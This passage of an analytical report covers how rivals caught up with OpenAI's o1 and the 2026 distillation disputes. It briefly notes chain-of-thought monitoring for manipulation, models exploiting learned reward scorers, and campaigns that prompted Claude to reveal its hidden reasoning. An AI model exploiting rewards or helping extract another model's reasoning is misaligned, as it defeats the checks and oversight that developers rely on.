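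Ellis's colleagues at GCHQ had a proof that public-key cryptography was possible, but they made no progress for almost four years, until a newcomer with the right training heard about the problem. The proof did not convince everyone, perhaps because it relied on tables that nobody could build. OpenAI's scaling laws similarly gave rivals a theoretical reason to train very large models, but most of them waited until they had seen GPT-3. A working demonstration seems to persuade people more than an argument does. Secrecy also slowed GCHQ's own work by limiting how many mathematicians could hear about the problem.

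Differential cryptanalysis is the hardest case to explain by a lack of people looking. Many people attacked DES after 1977, and most of them would presumably have worked differently if they had known that a general method existed. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining it, and another cryptographer, Sean Murphy, published the method in 1990. This is only weak evidence that the demonstration helped, because a 1988 attack on FEAL had already used some of the ideas.

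When an AI company sells a model, it reveals that its method works, as OpenAI did with its reasoning model o1. This puts its rivals in Baker's position. The company can stay in GCHQ's position only before release, or with techniques that leave as little trace in the product as the reasoning behind the S-boxes did. Even then, it should expect less time than GCHQ had, because AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in 1970. Cottier's guess of six extra months for a hidden GPT-3 is much shorter than most of the cryptographic leads.

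## OpenAI o1: hidden reasoning and its imitation

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. As with GPT-4, OpenAI did not publish its method, and this time it also hid part of what the model wrote. Rivals still had comparable models within about four months. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, then published its method, so outsiders can see which parts it had to work out for itself and which were already public.

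### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Researchers had known for years that language models solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI went further and trained o1 on its own chains of thought by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and drop approaches that weren't working.

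On the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems per attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the fuller version, o1, which was not yet released, solved 74.4%. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to think about each question. The announcement did not name the base model, describe the practice problems or explain what counted as a success. An obvious guess was that OpenAI rewarded correct final answers to problems that a computer can check, and DeepSeek later showed that this method works.

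Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI wanted to check the full text for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating someone. It argued that this works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show customers unfiltered reasoning. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", without elaborating. The competitive worry was presumably that a rival could train a model on the raw text and skip much of the reinforcement learning. Customers still pay for the hidden text, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

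OpenAI's announcement did include o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems, so rivals could see examples of successful reasoning. In a talk in October, OpenAI researchers also described behaviors the model had learned through reinforcement learning, such as dividing problems into steps and correcting errors.

### From rumour to imitation

OpenAI began the project behind o1 long before it released the model. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level math problems, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that the company had renamed it Strawberry. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* uses Strawberry as another name for o1.

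If the first reports, in November 2023, described the same technique, OpenAI had it at least ten months before the release, though it is unclear how much of the eventual method worked in November. September 2024 is a more sensible end date for the pre-release period than the date of the reports. The reports were arguably the first public sign of the technique, but they gave rivals only a code name and a rumour, with no result to check.

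| Date | Model | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 2.3 |
| 5 December 2024 | o1, full version (OpenAI) | 2.8 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 3.2 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) and k1.5 (Moonshot) | 4.3 |

DeepSeek claimed that its November model performed at o1-preview's level in mathematics. Google called Flash Thinking experimental and did not publish its training method, so outsiders can't tell whether Google reached the same kind of model by the same route. Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's R1, released on the same day in January, were the first models with reported scores level with the full o1's. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Du, Gao and colleagues at Moonshot reported that their model scored 77.5% on AIME and reached the 94th percentile in competitive programming. Pandaily's trade-press article *Kimi k1.5* credited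 Moonshot as the first company outside OpenAI to match the full o1 rather than its "preview" or "mini" versions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero, which was an experiment in using reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which was the product. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a version of the company's V3 model trained only to predict text. Before any reinforcement learning, this base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems.

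At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program then checked whether each mathematical answer matched the known result and whether computer code passed a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, but the reasoning itself was not scored. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the answers because, during long training, the model tends to find answers that such a network wrongly scores highly.

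An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns the scores into a training signal. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r_i is the score of answer i and A_i is its "advantage". Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so that the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A success on a question that the model usually fails therefore counts three times as much as a success on one that it usually gets right.

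Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = average over the group of [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ].

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability the model gave that answer when it wrote it. Raising J makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function limits ρ_i to a range around 1, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single update. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β is a small weight on that drift.

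The settings could matter as much as the formula. Reinforcement-learning practitioners often set ε to about 0.2, so an answer earns no further credit once the model has made it 20% more likely. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets an answer earn credit until it is 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues found that a low value cut off the training signal for many tokens and a high one risked instability. A rival could not have learned this setting by using o1.

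GRPO learns nothing from a question if all the answers are wrong, because every score equals the mean. If the model has a probability p of solving a question on each try, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

If p is 1%, that is only 15%. If p is 15.6%, V3-Base's average on AIME, it is 93%. The true figures would differ because real questions vary in difficulty, but a weak base model clearly gives the algorithm few correct answers to learn from. This may be one reason the method did not produce a model like o1 earlier.

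R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME after 10,400 steps, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took its most common answer to each problem. Its answers became longer during training, although the training did not reward length. The word "wait", which typically begins a recheck of an earlier step, was almost absent early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

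R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages. In the table, Arena-Hard is a test of general requests in which another model judges the answers.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 77.0% |
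| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| R1, stage 3 | trained the base model again on 800,000 examples, mostly correct solutions from the stage 2 model | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, stage 4 | reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, some from models of human preference | 79.8% | 92.3% |

To produce the readable solutions in stage 1, human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote R1-Zero's correct answers in a more natural style. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning reliable. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer.

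The four stages together raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's. They made R1 pleasant to use, but nearly all of its mathematical ability came from the base model and a simple reward for correct answers. That core idea can be explained in a short conversation, so it would have been hard to keep secret.

### The parts that were already public

DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same formula for the advantage to train a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

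The model in that experiment had already been trained on worked solutions, a second neural network scored its answers, and each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero, by contrast, started from a much larger base model, a program scored its answers, and the limit eventually rose to 65,536 tokens. Nine of the 11 people who wrote the 2024 paper were also core contributors to R1.

GRPO was probably not essential. A lab without it could have used the usual alternative, PPO, which dates from 2017, though it would probably have needed more tuning. PPO trains a second model to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, which takes a lot of memory and is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse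 in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that a modified PPO reached 48.8% on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's method in a comparable test. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the two are effectively tied.

By the summer of 2024, the public literature thus contained the algorithm, the idea of checking answers automatically and evidence of a modest gain, but no evidence that a much longer run on a much larger model would produce something like o1. Du and colleagues wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. OpenAI's two charts supplied the missing evidence, so o1's main contribution may have been to show that the approach scaled, much as GPT-3 did for large models in 2020.

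The evidence for this is circumstantial. Guo and colleagues credit two researchers with first showing that rewards for correct answers produce long chains of thought, but they don't date the discovery. DeepSeek released its preview ten weeks after o1-preview, which suggests it had already started work, perhaps because of the Q* rumours or for its own reasons. Sequoia Capital's podcast page describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading labs, so others were presumably looking as well. Moonshot's design was similarly simple and, like DeepSeek's, did not use a model that predicts the final score. The two companies reached much the same method in the same month, so it was probably not hard to find once people knew it existed.

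### Cheap to add, expensive to start from

The reinforcement learning was cheap by the standards of a frontier lab. Guo and colleagues put the total for R1-Zero, R1 and their training data at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5% of the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for the final run of V3. The R1 total excludes failed runs, staff and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that led DeepSeek to scale up.

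Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The rule of thumb for training compute gives nearly the same figure for the base model alone, using the 37 billion parameters active for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Epoch AI offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption.

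If the o1 figure is right, DeepSeek matched o1 on several benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. At the growth rates used earlier, a tenfold shortfall in compute should put an otherwise equal lab about ten months behind, not four. Part of the difference comes from timing, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 seven months later. If efficiency triples each year, seven months accounts for a factor of about 1.9, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, OpenAI may have used less compute than Epoch AI assumed, or the benchmarks may overstate R1's ability.

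DeepSeek's timeline limits how long OpenAI's secrecy could have delayed R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later. The final reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took nearly 12 days (about 278 hours). If the base model, V3-Base, was ready only shortly before V3's release, knowing OpenAI's recipe in September would have brought R1 forward by about two weeks at most. If it had been ready since October, R1 could have come as much as two or three months earlier. DeepSeek has not said when it finished V3-Base, so the delay can't be estimated more precisely from this case.

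Secrecy should have had a good chance of lengthening OpenAI's lead with o1. Anyone who already had a strong base model needed less than two weeks of computation to catch up, whereas rivals to GPT-4 had to buy chips and wait for very large runs, whatever they knew. Most of the catch-up time for o1 therefore went on noticing and reconstructing the method, which are the stages that secrecy can lengthen. Those stages took at most about four months, and part of that time was probably spent on the base model.

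### The dispute over R1's sources

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. If DeepSeek had built R1 largely from OpenAI's answers, R1 would be poor evidence that rivals can reconstruct a hidden method.

DeepSeek answered in a revised version of its paper, which *Nature* published after peer review in September 2025. Guo and colleagues state that they trained V3-Base only on e-books and web pages collected by ordinary crawling, and did not intentionally include synthetic data. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

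The dates support part of this answer. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the OpenAI text in its training data must have come from earlier models. That text could have made the base model better at mathematics, but it could not have shown how o1 reasons. OpenAI never gave o1's customers the raw reasoning, so even a company that queried o1 thousands of times would have collected only answers and summaries.

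R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning without any example solutions, as it practised on problems and a program checked the results. The modified PPO experiment provides independent support, since reinforcement learning improved a different base model without distillation. Epoch AI also repeats the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning in a wide range of environments typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, not just another model's outputs.

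DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't check the denial. The paper's account is also weaker for R1 than for R1-Zero, because R1 reused part of the data that DeepSeek had prepared for fine-tuning V3. At most, the dispute could change our estimate of how good the starting model was. That would still matter, because a better base model makes GRPO learn faster and is one possible explanation for the missing factor of five in compute.

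DeepSeek's results also show why OpenAI had reason to hide its reasoning text. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning from scratch, and 72.6% after DeepSeek trained it to imitate about 800,000 of R1's worked examples. For a lab with a smaller model, raw reasoning text was far more useful than the training method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and let users read its full chain of thought, so from January 2025 anyone could get such text without OpenAI. Large-scale copying of rivals' outputs became a separate dispute.

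### What rivals had not yet matched

The next table sets R1 against the December 2024 version of o1, using the scores in DeepSeek's paper.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
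| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer and trailed it on tasks that need broad knowledge. The largest gap was on factual questions, which fits the compute estimates, because reinforcement learning on problems teaches a model few new facts. DeepSeek's researchers also listed tool use as a weakness, since R1 could not call a search engine or a calculator, and they had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering. R1 handled only text, while o1 and Moonshot's k1.5 could also work with images. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, k1.5 scored 74.9%, against 73.9% for o1 in September.

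The scores are imperfect evidence. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. DeepSeek's filter for removing test questions from the training data also misses paraphrases, and the 2024 AIME took place before V3-Base's cutoff, so paraphrased questions may have been in its training data. But R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese contest held after the cutoff, against 67.6% for OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, so leaked questions probably don't explain its mathematics results. On 24 January 2025, Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, ranked R1 joint first with o1 and a Google model after adjusting for style.

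OpenAI's lead over its rivals was therefore a little over two months if measured from o1-preview to R1-Lite-Preview, and just over four months if measured from the o1 scores published in September to R1. Measured from the first reports of Q*, the lead was 12 to 14 months, most of which passed before rivals had any evidence that the method worked. If those dates are right, OpenAI got more of its lead from keeping o1 unreleased than from keeping its recipe secret after the release.

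The imitators did not catch up with OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, and reported that it scored 96.7% on the same AIME problems. It did not release o3 until April 2025, but when its rivals matched o1 in January, OpenAI was already testing a considerably better model.

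## Learning from a rival's outputs

A company that keeps its method secret usually still sells access to its model's answers, and a rival can train on them. In the dispute over R1, DeepSeek denied doing this, but its denial did not settle how much the practice helps. In 2026 American labs, and later the US government, accused several Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers. If such copying works well, a company can keep a technique secret and still lose much of the advantage it provides.

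### Training on somebody else's text

Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, described distillation in 2015. In their version, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a smaller "student" learns to match the whole list. For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next words. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for word v and q(v) is the student's, training lowers

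L = −Σ p(v) ln q(v), summed over all words,

which is smallest when q equals p. Suppose that halfway through a solution the teacher gives "so" 60%, "but" 30% and "wait" 10%. The student gets all three numbers from one example.

A rival can't do this with a closed model, because customers get the words without the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data. The rival collects the teacher's answers and trains its own model to predict them. The student sees only that the teacher wrote "so", and training lowers −ln q("so"). Since the teacher writes each word with the probability given by p, the average over many answers is still L. The rival is minimizing the same loss with noisier information, so it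 needs more text.

Developers use most of this text early in post-training, the stages that follow the main training run. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes before reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Lambert estimates in *How distillation is used today* that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts with good answers.

Imitating a stronger model lets a model learn from more questions in later reinforcement learning. With 16 answers per question, as in R1's training, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries can learn from only 15% of the questions. If imitation first raises its success rate to once in 10 tries, it can learn from 81%.

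A developer can also get this start without a teacher, as R1-Zero did. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes a fallback in which the model tries each problem many times, the developer fine-tunes it on the correct answers, and the process repeats. At a success rate of one in 100, each usable answer takes about 100 attempts instead of ten. The teacher's text therefore saves computing power at this stage.

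### What the answers leave out

A rival that collects a model's answers doesn't get the model's weights or training recipe. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, made a similar point in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026). She said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model, mainly the making of training data, but not steal a model outright. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes raw data, so a company that only distils has gained no insight in that sense. Toner notes, however, that distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

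The rival also has to run its own reinforcement learning. This stage needs the model's own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the compute. According to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, the hard parts are finding varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably, and running the process at scale. Published recipes include reinforcement learning. In Lambert's summary, Z.AI's GLM-5 went through fine-tuning and then three rounds of it, for reasoning, multi-step tasks with tools, and general use.

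Newer distillation methods may favour the teacher model's owner. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists on-policy distillation among the techniques that labs now use in post-training. In this method, the student model writes an answer and the teacher scores it word by word, which normally requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones, but not with a closed model that returns only text.

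Breadth is also hard to copy into a small model. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's written solutions, and Epoch AI compared the results. Size here means the number of parameters used for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest maths) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
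| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is probably because worked solutions teach a way of reasoning, while science questions also require facts, which a small model has less room to store. Even the 32-billion-parameter student scored nine points below R1 on GPQA. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has about 21 times as many in total.

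These students had better material than a closed lab's rival would normally get, because they learned from R1's full reasoning. Choosing a teacher is also hard. Text from a strong teacher sometimes makes the student worse. Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models.

However, a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert cites Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the company's larger Opus model even though, in his view, much of its strength came from distilling Opus.

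### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google also reported distillation attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the most detailed account. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic sent two senators a letter dated 10 June that accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 other accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

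| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding over many steps, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, long multi-step tasks |

By Anthropic's figures, the Alibaba operators averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, more than four times as many as DeepSeek made in total. Lambert thought DeepSeek's use was probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model. He suspected that Anthropic put DeepSeek first because it was the best known.

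Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign to learn from Claude's outputs while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival that copies outputs can therefore start learning from a better model within a day of its release.

Outsiders can't check these numbers. Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns to the company behind it with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases evidence from other firms. SCSP, an American think tank that supports tougher protection, describes the counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba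 fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that the company was asking Washington for help while investors wondered how well it could defend its position.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six firms of distillation, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the earlier four, and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

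Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, in which case the list is little help in explaining how DeepSeek matched o1 in January. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had judged from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The agencies may have evidence he lacked, but they published none that would settle the question.

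Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. DeepSeek had already denied the earlier accusation over R1. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House version of the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The day after the agencies' advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It accused the United States of a double standard, since American companies distil too, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times.

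American labs have also trained models on other labs' outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had done so with OpenAI's, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* recounts that the American lab Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in fine-tuning its Inkling model, which was lawful because Moonshot had released Kimi openly. The American companies complain of breach of contract and deception, since their terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

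### How much it helps

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Either figure is much larger than the roughly 4 billion tokens of R1's solutions that DeepSeek used for its Qwen students, or the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. But DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the copied text could hardly replace that run. Both estimates depend on a guess of 10,000 tokens or more per exchange, because Anthropic reported exchanges, not tokens. The US agencies wrote only of "billions of tokens" from all six companies.

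Epoch AI then asked how much computing power such text saves. By its comparison, the distilled Qwen models reached their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would need, but the saving on GPQA was only several-fold. There is little evidence about the saving over a wider set of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. They do nearly as well on many tests, though they are weaker at recalling facts, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

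Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Compute gaps can be that large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

If "several-fold" means three to five, then by the conversion used earlier the saving is equivalent to 12 × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 5 months at the low end and 12 × ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 7 months at the high end. A tenfold deficit is equivalent to about ten months, so distillation would leave a rival with that deficit three to five months behind. This probably overstates the benefit of distillation, because it applies the saving to all of a developer's compute, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

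Lambert doubts that anyone could measure the effect in months. In February he thought the MiniMax and Moonshot data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but did not consider distillation a crucial factor for the Chinese labs. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final ability. He expects copied answers to help most when a developer enters a field with little to start from, such as research-level physics.

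Toner's view is close to his. She told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that the significance of this could not be judged from public information. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they follow so quickly, and warned against policy that assumes Chinese progress depends only on theft.

Some American officials disagree. One told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one early project, in November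 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. This evidence shows that the practice is common but gives little indication of how much it improved the models.

The people making the strongest claims have not quantified them. The agencies say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, but they don't estimate that cost. Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied text, and then put both through full reinforcement learning.

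The closest evidence is DeepSeek's Qwen experiment, in which imitating R1 raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score much more than reinforcement learning alone did. But the model was modest and learned from complete reasoning text, and DeepSeek did not report results from further reinforcement learning after the imitation. The critics have a stake as well, since Lambert builds open models and the Zyphra researcher says his own company distils.

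### Hiding, blocking and sharing alarms

Closed labs protect the reasoning text first. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google initially let users read Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning makes sense because, according to Lambert, answers without it would be very hard to train on. But it doesn't fully work. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both tried to get Claude to write out its reasoning, and it now runs software that looks for such requests. Open-weight models that show their reasoning have also become much stronger since OpenAI decided to hide o1's.

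Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and in 2026 it tightened its checks on new accounts. A company can go further and withhold its best model from general customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Both approaches reduce sales. Toner warned that many of the ways to catch distillers would also flag ordinary customers. The agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for training without harming honest users. Wrongly suspected customers would presumably get worse answers without knowing why.

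Companies also began to warn each other. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. According to Toner, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information allows some of this sharing, but company lawyers have advised limiting it for fear of antitrust liability. She asked the Justice Department to say clearly that joint defence is allowed, and urged Congress to avoid measures aimed only at distillation.

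The US government's response grew firmer over the year. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the accusation in a memo. The proposals included sharing intelligence with the companies, developing best practices for detection and finding ways to hold foreign firms accountable, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves. In July Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table".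 On 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Lambert thinks chip limits would do more than any attempt to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to block completely. He still wants companies to stop abuse of their services. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he objects mainly to the phrase "distillation attacks", which he fears will discredit an ordinary research method. Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrict distillation, since copying on this scale requires advanced chips.

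Even a complete block on distillation might not hold rivals back for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. The Zyphra essay predicts that Chinese labs would pay human experts to write solutions, as American labs already do. The Chinese labs prefer to copy models because it is cheaper and easier.

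### The gap by late 2026

SCSP used Epoch AI's capabilities index to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that distillation closed the gap. Chinese developers gained most of their ground before January 2025, whereas the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024" and Anthropic's large counts come from 2026. In 2025, when the agencies say distillation was already central, the American lead grew again. But undetected earlier copying could explain some of the first gain, and the lead might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark data can't separate the Chinese companies' own progress from what they copied.

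The measures of 2026 have not visibly changed the gap either, and it is too early to expect them to. Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing posts about their defences in October and November, according to a reading list from Lambert and Brand's podcast. Developers can also keep using answers they have already collected, so models trained on answers from the spring of 2026 may still be released in 2027.

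## Researchers who change employers

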